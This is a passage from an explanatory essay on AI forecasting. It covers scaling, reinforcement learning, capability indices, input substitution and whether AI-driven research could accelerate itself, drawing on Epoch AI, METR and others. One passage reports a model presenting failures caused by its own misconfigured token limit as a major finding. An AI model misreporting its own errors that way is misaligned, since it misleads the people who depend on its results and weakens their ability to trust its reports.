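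OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten to the millionfold growth in pretraining between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. In the data behind Epoch AI's capability index, it scored 137.6, against 126.2 for the original GPT-4. That made it the best model of its kind, but o1, a different kind of model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7.

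The same data don't show a plateau in ordinary models. Their best score rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, and then 10 points in the 11 months up to GPT-4.5. (The early scores are uncertain by several points either way.) So the press reports appeared while scores were rising fairly quickly. The reports were probably right that the companies were disappointed, because the companies had expected more from such an expensive model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about 3 points behind GPT-4.5 and cost a tenth as much per output token.

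### Training on answers that a program can check

The models that overtook GPT-4.5 relied on reinforcement learning. A developer gives a pretrained model a problem, such as a maths competition question with a known answer or a coding task with tests to pass. The model writes many attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning, and a program checks the results. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

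The reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek made popular compares each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at it. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and each success earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all 16 fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason it works much better after a lot of pretraining.

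DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training alone raised a model's score on AIME, a hard American maths competition, from 15.6% to 71%. The model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, though nobody had taught it to write longer ones, and it learned to repair errors by stopping to re-examine earlier steps and try a different approach.

LeCun's formula implied that longer answers would be worse. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* collects results from several reasoning models and finds that they typically go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark when they use 100 times as much compute to answer, as OpenAI's o1 did on AIME. These models still write one token at a time, so the prediction behind LeCun's objection to that method proved wrong within two years.

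A weaker version of LeCun's argument has held up. In a separate paper on AI agents, Ord found that their failures on long tasks fit a roughly constant risk for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks would then manage about 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour ones. This is LeCun's curve with minutes in place of tokens, except that the risk per minute has been falling steadily with each new generation of models.

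Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model, would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match the reasoning model o1 on three maths and science benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had achieved about the same scale-up through more pretraining, at far greater expense.

### What the capability index measures

Scores on a single benchmark are a poor guide to progress over several years, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out a way to put many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from school testing, where pupils often sit different exams:

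$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. The $e$ is the mathematical constant, not LeCun's error rate. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from a large table of results.

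The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but differences in points can be translated into benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a gain of 13 points takes a model from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same improvement takes 35 points. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch's scale has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, going from 20% to 80% takes about a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. At 6 points a year, it takes more than two years on ARC-AGI and nearly six on WeirdML.

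According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the METR time horizon when the index was launched. The research group METR measures this horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the conversion still holds, a gain of 14 points a year multiplies the horizon by about 7 each year, and a gain of 6 points a year multiplies it by about 2.3.

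The faster progress shows up on other measures too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures and judged each by how well it predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks). Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

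The fourth measure, the second version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on such conditions. It also has only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. But the other three measures focus heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

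The comparison between 14 and 6 also does not show that reasoning alone caused the acceleration. The record for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5, after which the leading companies put their best work into reasoning, so nobody knows how fast non-reasoning models would have improved with the same effort. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* fitted a line with one bend, in April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The bend came five months before the first reasoning model, so other improvements probably contributed.

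A single score also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a maths version of the index and 164 on a software version, where an Anthropic model was ahead. Its overall score rose from an initial 166 to 169 by late October because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive. Developers can also train models for the benchmarks, which would make the index overstate the models' abilities.

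### Ord's limit on reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in November 2025 that progress from reinforcement learning would soon stall. He compared two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Raising it from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute. As a rule of thumb, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by some factor helps as much as multiplying the length of the reasoning by the square root of that factor.

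A likely reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model little information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

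Ord thinks reinforcement learning has nevertheless been good value, because developers started with so little of it. If it added 1% to the cost of pretraining for the first reasoning models, ten times as much added only 10%. This advantage ends when reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, and xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. A further tenfold increase then multiplies the total training cost by $(1 + 10)/2 = 5.5$, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord estimated that matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase, or five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing one. He forecast "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, after which most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

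The index allows a rough test. Ord treats the steps from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5 as tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. Those steps added 4.4 and 2.9 points. Two more steps of that size would have taken the record from 150 to between 156 and 159. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported a top score of 169, and a month later the record was 174. The gain since GPT-5 therefore equals about six such steps in 15 months, with no sign of a slowdown.

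This doesn't refute Ord's reading of the charts, because developers changed more than reinforcement learning. They also used more pretraining compute, better algorithms and longer reasoning, and they don't publish how much each contributed. If the gains came mainly from longer reasoning, Ord would have been right about the mechanism, and users would bear the higher cost every time they ran the model. But the evidence for his rule is weak. It comes mostly from OpenAI's charts of a single competition, and the company had removed the absolute numbers from the horizontal axes.

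The rule also holds the training recipe fixed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare recipes. Each recipe's gains followed an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling. Some recipes had higher ceilings, while many smaller choices affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. So Ord is right that the gains from a given recipe run out, but a forecaster who extends one recipe's curve will miss the improvement when developers switch to another. People who extended the pretraining trend through 2024 missed an improvement in this way.

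SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* made the optimistic forecast that training on checkable tasks would let agents work coherently for longer and progress to "fully automated remote office work". It also suggested that no further paradigm might be needed before general AI. It gave no date, so the forecast can't be proven wrong, but we can at least test whether agents can do the office work.

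### Learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel identified a different obstacle, which is that language models don't learn on the job. A new employee is often not much use at first but becomes valuable over months by learning from mistakes and feedback, while a language model's weights stay fixed after training. Patel compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing down what went wrong for the next student. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032.

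Developers could keep training a model on each customer's work, but training on new material tends to overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It would also give each customer different weights, and a chip can serve hundreds of people cheaply only because they share the same ones. Adding a small set of extra weights for each customer reduces the cost problem but doesn't solve the forgetting.

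Developers let agents keep notes and search them later. They also release new models every few months, so a weakness that many users report may disappear without the model having learned from any one user. The evidence suggests that notes and instructions are an imperfect substitute for such learning. When Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included far too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart. This supports Patel only weakly, because the test allowed one attempt and couldn't measure whether a model improves over weeks of feedback.

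| Forecast | Input grade | Output grade |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: a single layer can't compute XOR | Real | – |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: deeper networks probably won't help | Circumvented by 1986 | – |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning beats radiologists within five years | Real, so he was wrong | – |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is reaching diminishing returns | Delayed; pretraining may have got there in late 2024 | Circumvented |
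| LeCun, 2023: long answers fail because errors compound | Circumvented | Circumvented |
| Press reports, 2024: bigger pretraining runs disappoint | Real, though ordinary models kept improving | Circumvented |
| Ord, 2025: cheap gains from reinforcement learning end a jump or two after GPT-5 | Unknown, as companies don't publish the figures | Delayed, or circumvented if the cheap gains have ended |
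| Patel, 2025: even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Altman's "there is no wall" isn't in the table because it had no date or measure. Capability has kept rising since he wrote it, but he could have counted almost any outcome as a success.

### What the sceptics said would stay hard

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). This result is hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks can only interpolate between examples they have seen.

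Marcus could reply that Lean is the kind of symbolic tool he had recommended. He would have a point, since Lean's checker makes the result trustworthy and provides a clear training signal. But the neural network found and wrote the argument. Marcus expected symbolic tools to play a much larger part in the reasoning, so he can claim some credit for recommending the combination but not much for forecasting that deep learning would stall.

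That same month, the best models fell short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own business. Hong graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the capability index. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which suggests that asking a model to check itself won't bring its work up to the standard.

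*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran in an earlier round. The model set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. A careful research assistant would have suspected the setup first. The models attempting Epoch's work did best at well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, and worst when they had to use judgment.

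This is close to what Marcus meant in 2018 by open-ended inference and answers that people can't fully trust. A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining items may be the hardest, and someone has to find and fix every mistake before the work is usable.

Sceptics can draw only limited conclusions from "no model on any task", however. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once models can do it will always consist of tasks they can't do. In the November round, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, but not the standard for employees.

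The Remote Labor Index keeps the same tasks over time, so it is better suited to measuring change. It consists of real freelance projects, including architecture, video and graphic design, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, completed 15.8%. Better software around the models accounts for part of the increase. The best agent in those results still fails on more than four fifths of the projects, so SemiAnalysis's automated office has not arrived, but AI is evidently also getting better at work that no program can check.

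In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job with AI, and it failed at every task. He expects that to change by the end of the decade. The outcome can settle part of the question of whether AI methods will stall.

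## How one input substitutes for another, and when it cannot

Developers got around most of the shortages described so far by using more of something else. Economists study such replacements with a production function, a formula for how much output a company can get from given amounts of its inputs. The constant-elasticity version, for two inputs, is

$$Y = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

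Here $Y$ is output, $K$ and $L$ are the amounts of the two inputs, such as compute and researchers' labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight on $K$, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $Y = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

The elasticity, $\sigma$, measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$% less of it relative to the other. Suppose the price of compute doubles while salaries stay the same. At an elasticity of 2, the company uses a quarter as much compute per researcher, so it spends less on compute relative to salaries. At 0.5, it uses 71% as much, so it spends more. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Memory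 looked like a complement in 2026, when its price rose about 4.5-fold and buyers still bought slightly more, though demand was also growing.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each, and only the second increases. At an elasticity of 2, a tenfold increase multiplies output by $(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{10})^2$, or about 4.3.

| Elasticity | Second input doubled | Raised tenfold | Raised a hundredfold | Most that output can ever reach |
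|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.39× | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, output always has a ceiling, because the term for the plentiful input shrinks towards zero and leaves only the term for the fixed input. At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the starting output, which could take years to reach. The ceiling also depends on the weight of the fixed input. If that weight is 10% instead of 50%, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 10 times the starting output.

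The formula uses a constant elasticity, but in practice elasticity usually changes over time. In the first months of a shortage, a company can do little except pay higher prices, but later it finds more alternatives. A forecaster who measures substitution over a few months will therefore tend to overestimate the damage over five years.

### Five ways to replace a scarce input

AI companies have used five main kinds of substitution, which differ a great deal in speed.

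| Substitution | How fast it works | Whether it can be repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Paying more | Days to months for existing stock, years for new factories | Yes, while buyers expect to earn the money back |
| Reallocating from other users | Weeks to months | Only until the other users have little left to give up |
| Spending a plentiful input to save a scarce one | Days to months once the technique exists | Yes, but each round usually saves less |
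| Redesigning the method | Months to years | Each redesign works once, though others may follow |
| Changing what is scaled | Years, on no reliable schedule | Rarely, and nobody knows how often |

Paying more gets a buyer supplied sooner, but it increases total supply only when suppliers respond by building more capacity. Until then, other buyers get less, as phone makers did with memory.

Companies also reallocate compute internally. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI can't keep increasing it at that rate. The leading labs' growing share of the world's chips has the same limit.

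Developers can sometimes substitute a plentiful input for a scarce one just by changing a setting. A developer short of memory can recalculate results instead of storing them, and one short of training text can use more compute on the text it has. Which substitution makes sense depends on which input is plentiful at the time.

A redesign can save far more, but many parts of an AI system can be improved only so much. If a program already uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity, perfect software could at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also expect better filtering of pretraining text to be a one-time gain, whereas developers may be able to keep producing new material for post-training.

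Improving one part also leaves the others unchanged. Suppose two steps each use half the compute needed to train a model. If engineers cut one step's compute to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If they eliminate the step, efficiency only doubles. These gains match the bottom row of the first table because steps whose compute adds up behave like inputs with an elasticity of 0.5.

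When developers change what they scale, they replace the production function. As they moved from ever larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, new text became less important, and memory bandwidth and problems with checkable answers became more important. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers may overcome a shortage of good training data relatively smoothly by letting agents generate their own data as they interact with simulations and the real world. This is plausible, but a forecaster who relies on it should give a date and a probability, just as someone forecasting a shortage should.

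### How prices direct research

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, people put more effort into inventions that save it. The incentive also grows with total spending on the input. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. For a company that spends $10 million a year on compute, a 1% saving is worth $100,000, which might not cover an engineer's salary. At Anthropic's recent rate of nearly $40 billion a year, it is worth about $400 million.

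Researchers also have an incentive to work on the plentiful input, because an invention that uses it has a larger market. The economist Daron Acemoglu showed in a standard model that the effect of prices outweighs this incentive when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. In that model, research turns towards the scarce input exactly when a shortage would do the most harm.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that while compute is growing quickly, a company has little reason to look for algorithms that would be useful only if growth stopped. This may explain why developers know so little about getting the best from small amounts of compute. Academic researchers, who have few chips, already do some work on such algorithms, and a long compute shortage would give large companies a reason to join them. Similarly, researchers began the recent experiments on training with limited text before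 a text shortage had clearly arrived.

Forecasters can't assume that such research will succeed or finish in time. Redesigning a chip takes years, so companies won't fund a redesign in response to a price rise that everyone expects to end by next summer. Research can also increase demand for the input it saves. If better algorithms let each chip do more valuable work, companies will bid more for chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd treats rising compute prices as a possible sign that this is happening, with algorithms improving faster than the chip supply is growing. A high price therefore shows that buyers want more of an input, but it is weak evidence that AI progress has slowed.

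### When inputs are complements

Some inputs are very hard to replace. A company with 100,000 chips and enough electricity for 60,000 can run only 60,000, and buying more chips won't help. When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is zero, the scarcest input alone limits output. The effect of a shortage is harder to predict when two inputs have always grown together, because nobody knows what would happen if one stopped growing.

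Better algorithms can substitute for more compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms. If spending stopped growing, the same method would still give 4.5-fold growth a year, but this assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without the larger budgets.

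Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that gains from better algorithms depend on the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues report their finding that algorithmic progress in pretraining was 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 98 and less than 8. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore be progress in making use of very large runs.

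Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ is 100 and $T$ is 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising $T$ to 100 while $A$ stays at 100 increases capability to 10,000. If AI progress worked this way, even a brilliant team would soon stop making progress with a fixed set of chips.

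A more hopeful explanation of the same evidence is that researchers found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers were planning large runs. If so, a compute shortage would redirect them toward algorithms that suit smaller ones. The historical data can't separate the two explanations, because compute at the leading companies has never stopped growing for long. It is reasonable to expect that algorithms would keep improving after a compute slowdown, but more slowly than before.

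Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would follow if compute were the only input that mattered. Suppose the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the compute available for experiments, $E$, and that ideas get harder to find as algorithms get better. In the long run, the growth rates are then linked by

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

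where $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the growth rate of METR's time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models that complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

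They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. In both families, time horizons rose with training compute at similar rates, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the assumption now in dispute, that labour makes no difference to algorithmic progress.

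### Whether scarce compute would hold back AI researchers

If AI systems take over AI research, the supply of research labour could grow enormously, because a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Better algorithms would then let it run more and better copies on the same hardware, and these would find still better algorithms. Some people call the extreme version of this feedback loop a software-only intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute for experiments would limit progress.

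Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, reviewed the arguments in 2025 and thought that a lack of compute was unlikely to stop such a process in its early stages, though it might later. One argument for this view is that researchers can make up for fewer experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully, and by running small ones first. Sceptics answer that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to run the large test too.

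Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. Their model of algorithmic progress is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where $F$ is the constant-elasticity function, $K$ is research compute and $L$ is labour, including AI labour. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace, and $\phi$ shows whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. If the elasticity is above 1, explosive growth requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it is below 1, the frozen compute caps $F$, and explosive growth requires $\phi > 1$. They find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

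One study collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 pairs of company and year. It examined how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

A second version of the analysis measured the compute input as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of as raw compute. It estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that the inputs are near-perfect complements.

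The same history can support both answers, as an example with invented figures shows. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 380 times as much of it per employee, the elasticity is high, at about 2.6. But if the largest training runs also grow 380-fold, the number of large experiments per employee stays the same, although each one costs 38 times as much relative to wages. Companies don't cut back despite the higher price, which implies an elasticity of zero.

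The question is therefore whether researchers need bigger experiments as models get bigger. We can't tell from the data, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. They assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which implies a much higher ratio of research to training compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

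The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as similar, but it is below 1, the dividing line in their own theory. Crossing that line might matter less in practice than the theory suggests, because with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 caps research output at more than 300 times its original level. That would rule out infinite growth but still allow a very large acceleration.

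Even within research labour, the tasks AI can't do can become a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks and lets better technology shrink the share that only humans can do. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI does 90% of them at unlimited speed. If people put the same effort as before into the remaining 10%, research goes at most ten times faster. If they move all their effort to those tasks, each task gets ten times as much and the maximum speedup rises to 100 times. The paper leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so its results apply only where those limits don't hold research back.

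*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a literature review, calls the evidence on compute mixed. It cites estimates that once AI does all the research, labour would grow fast enough to outpace diminishing returns. Progress accelerates if the relevant ratio is above 1, and the estimates put it between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The review acknowledges that these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

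Cunningham and colleagues avoided estimating the elasticity and asked how strong the whole feedback loop is. They multiplied three numbers, and progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the product exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index, which is unknown;
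- the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5, so that a tenfold improvement adds about 15 points.

For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 was 16 points above the model that Anthropic had released with its first coding agent, so even if the fourfold gain was real, it came to only about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers nearly twelve times as productive. The conclusion was that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be getting stronger.

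In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than those of human contributors. So a company can have plenty of AI labour and still run short of good ideas.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

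Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

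Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, summarises the published figures. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the capability index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

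METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has partly been catching up.

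This was more than some well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute stays on its old trend, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labour must rise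 by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's best guess for the current labour multiple was about 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

A fourfold productivity gain is a demanding standard. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes it as AI help worth as much as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and these staff were using more capable models than those in the spring survey, so the figure doesn't show that the loop has reached 15% per point.

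Cotra's calculation also gives a rough test of the elasticity. This table shows how much labour would have to increase for research to go 2.5 times as fast if experimental compute stayed on its old trend and the weights were equal.

| Elasticity | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7× |
| 1 | 6.3× |
| 0.8 | 8.2× |
| 0.5 | Impossible, as the ceiling is 2× |

If AI labour alone produced the acceleration, labour and compute can't be as complementary as assumed in the bottom row. But compute for experiments probably also grew faster than its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's exclusion of faster growth in training compute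 doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. For progress to go 2.5 times as fast with compute on its old trend, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold. If research compute had instead grown to three times its old trend, labour would need to rise only 2.2-fold, and the extra labour would account for about 46% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. The tripling is an invented figure, since Anthropic doesn't publish the real one.

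Because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, the past year didn't test what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. AI labour also needs chips to run on, so in a shortage the agents would compete with their experiments for hardware.

METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. That is a forecast that no limit will bind, and graders can check it in late 2027, so its verdict for now is "not yet due". Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's view of the bottlenecks also changed several times during the assessment.

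Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the first table in this section, doubling one input raises output 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46-fold at 2, a difference no manager could detect. A tenfold increase would make the difference clear, raising output 1.8-fold at 0.5 and 4.3-fold at 2. Companies can't hire ten times the staff for a test, but they could give randomly chosen teams ten times as many AI agents and hold the compute for experiments fixed.

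## How wrong assumptions about inputs moved AI timelines

Forecasters also use the growth of inputs to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. The usual calculation treats compute as the binding constraint and fits on one line:

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(R/C_0)}{\log_{10} g}$$

Here $R$ is the effective compute the AI will need, $C_0$ is the effective compute of today's largest training run, and $g$ is the factor by which that figure grows each year. The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still needed, and the denominator is the number gained per year. An AI that needs a million times today's effective compute is six years away at tenfold growth and nearly 13 years away at threefold growth.

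The growth factor is the product of growth in spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who somewhat underestimates each of the three can predict a date that is decades too late.

### The Bio Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020, in a draft report usually called Bio Anchors. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists her six estimates, or anchors, and the weight she gave each.

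| Anchor | Compute needed for training | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain performs from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
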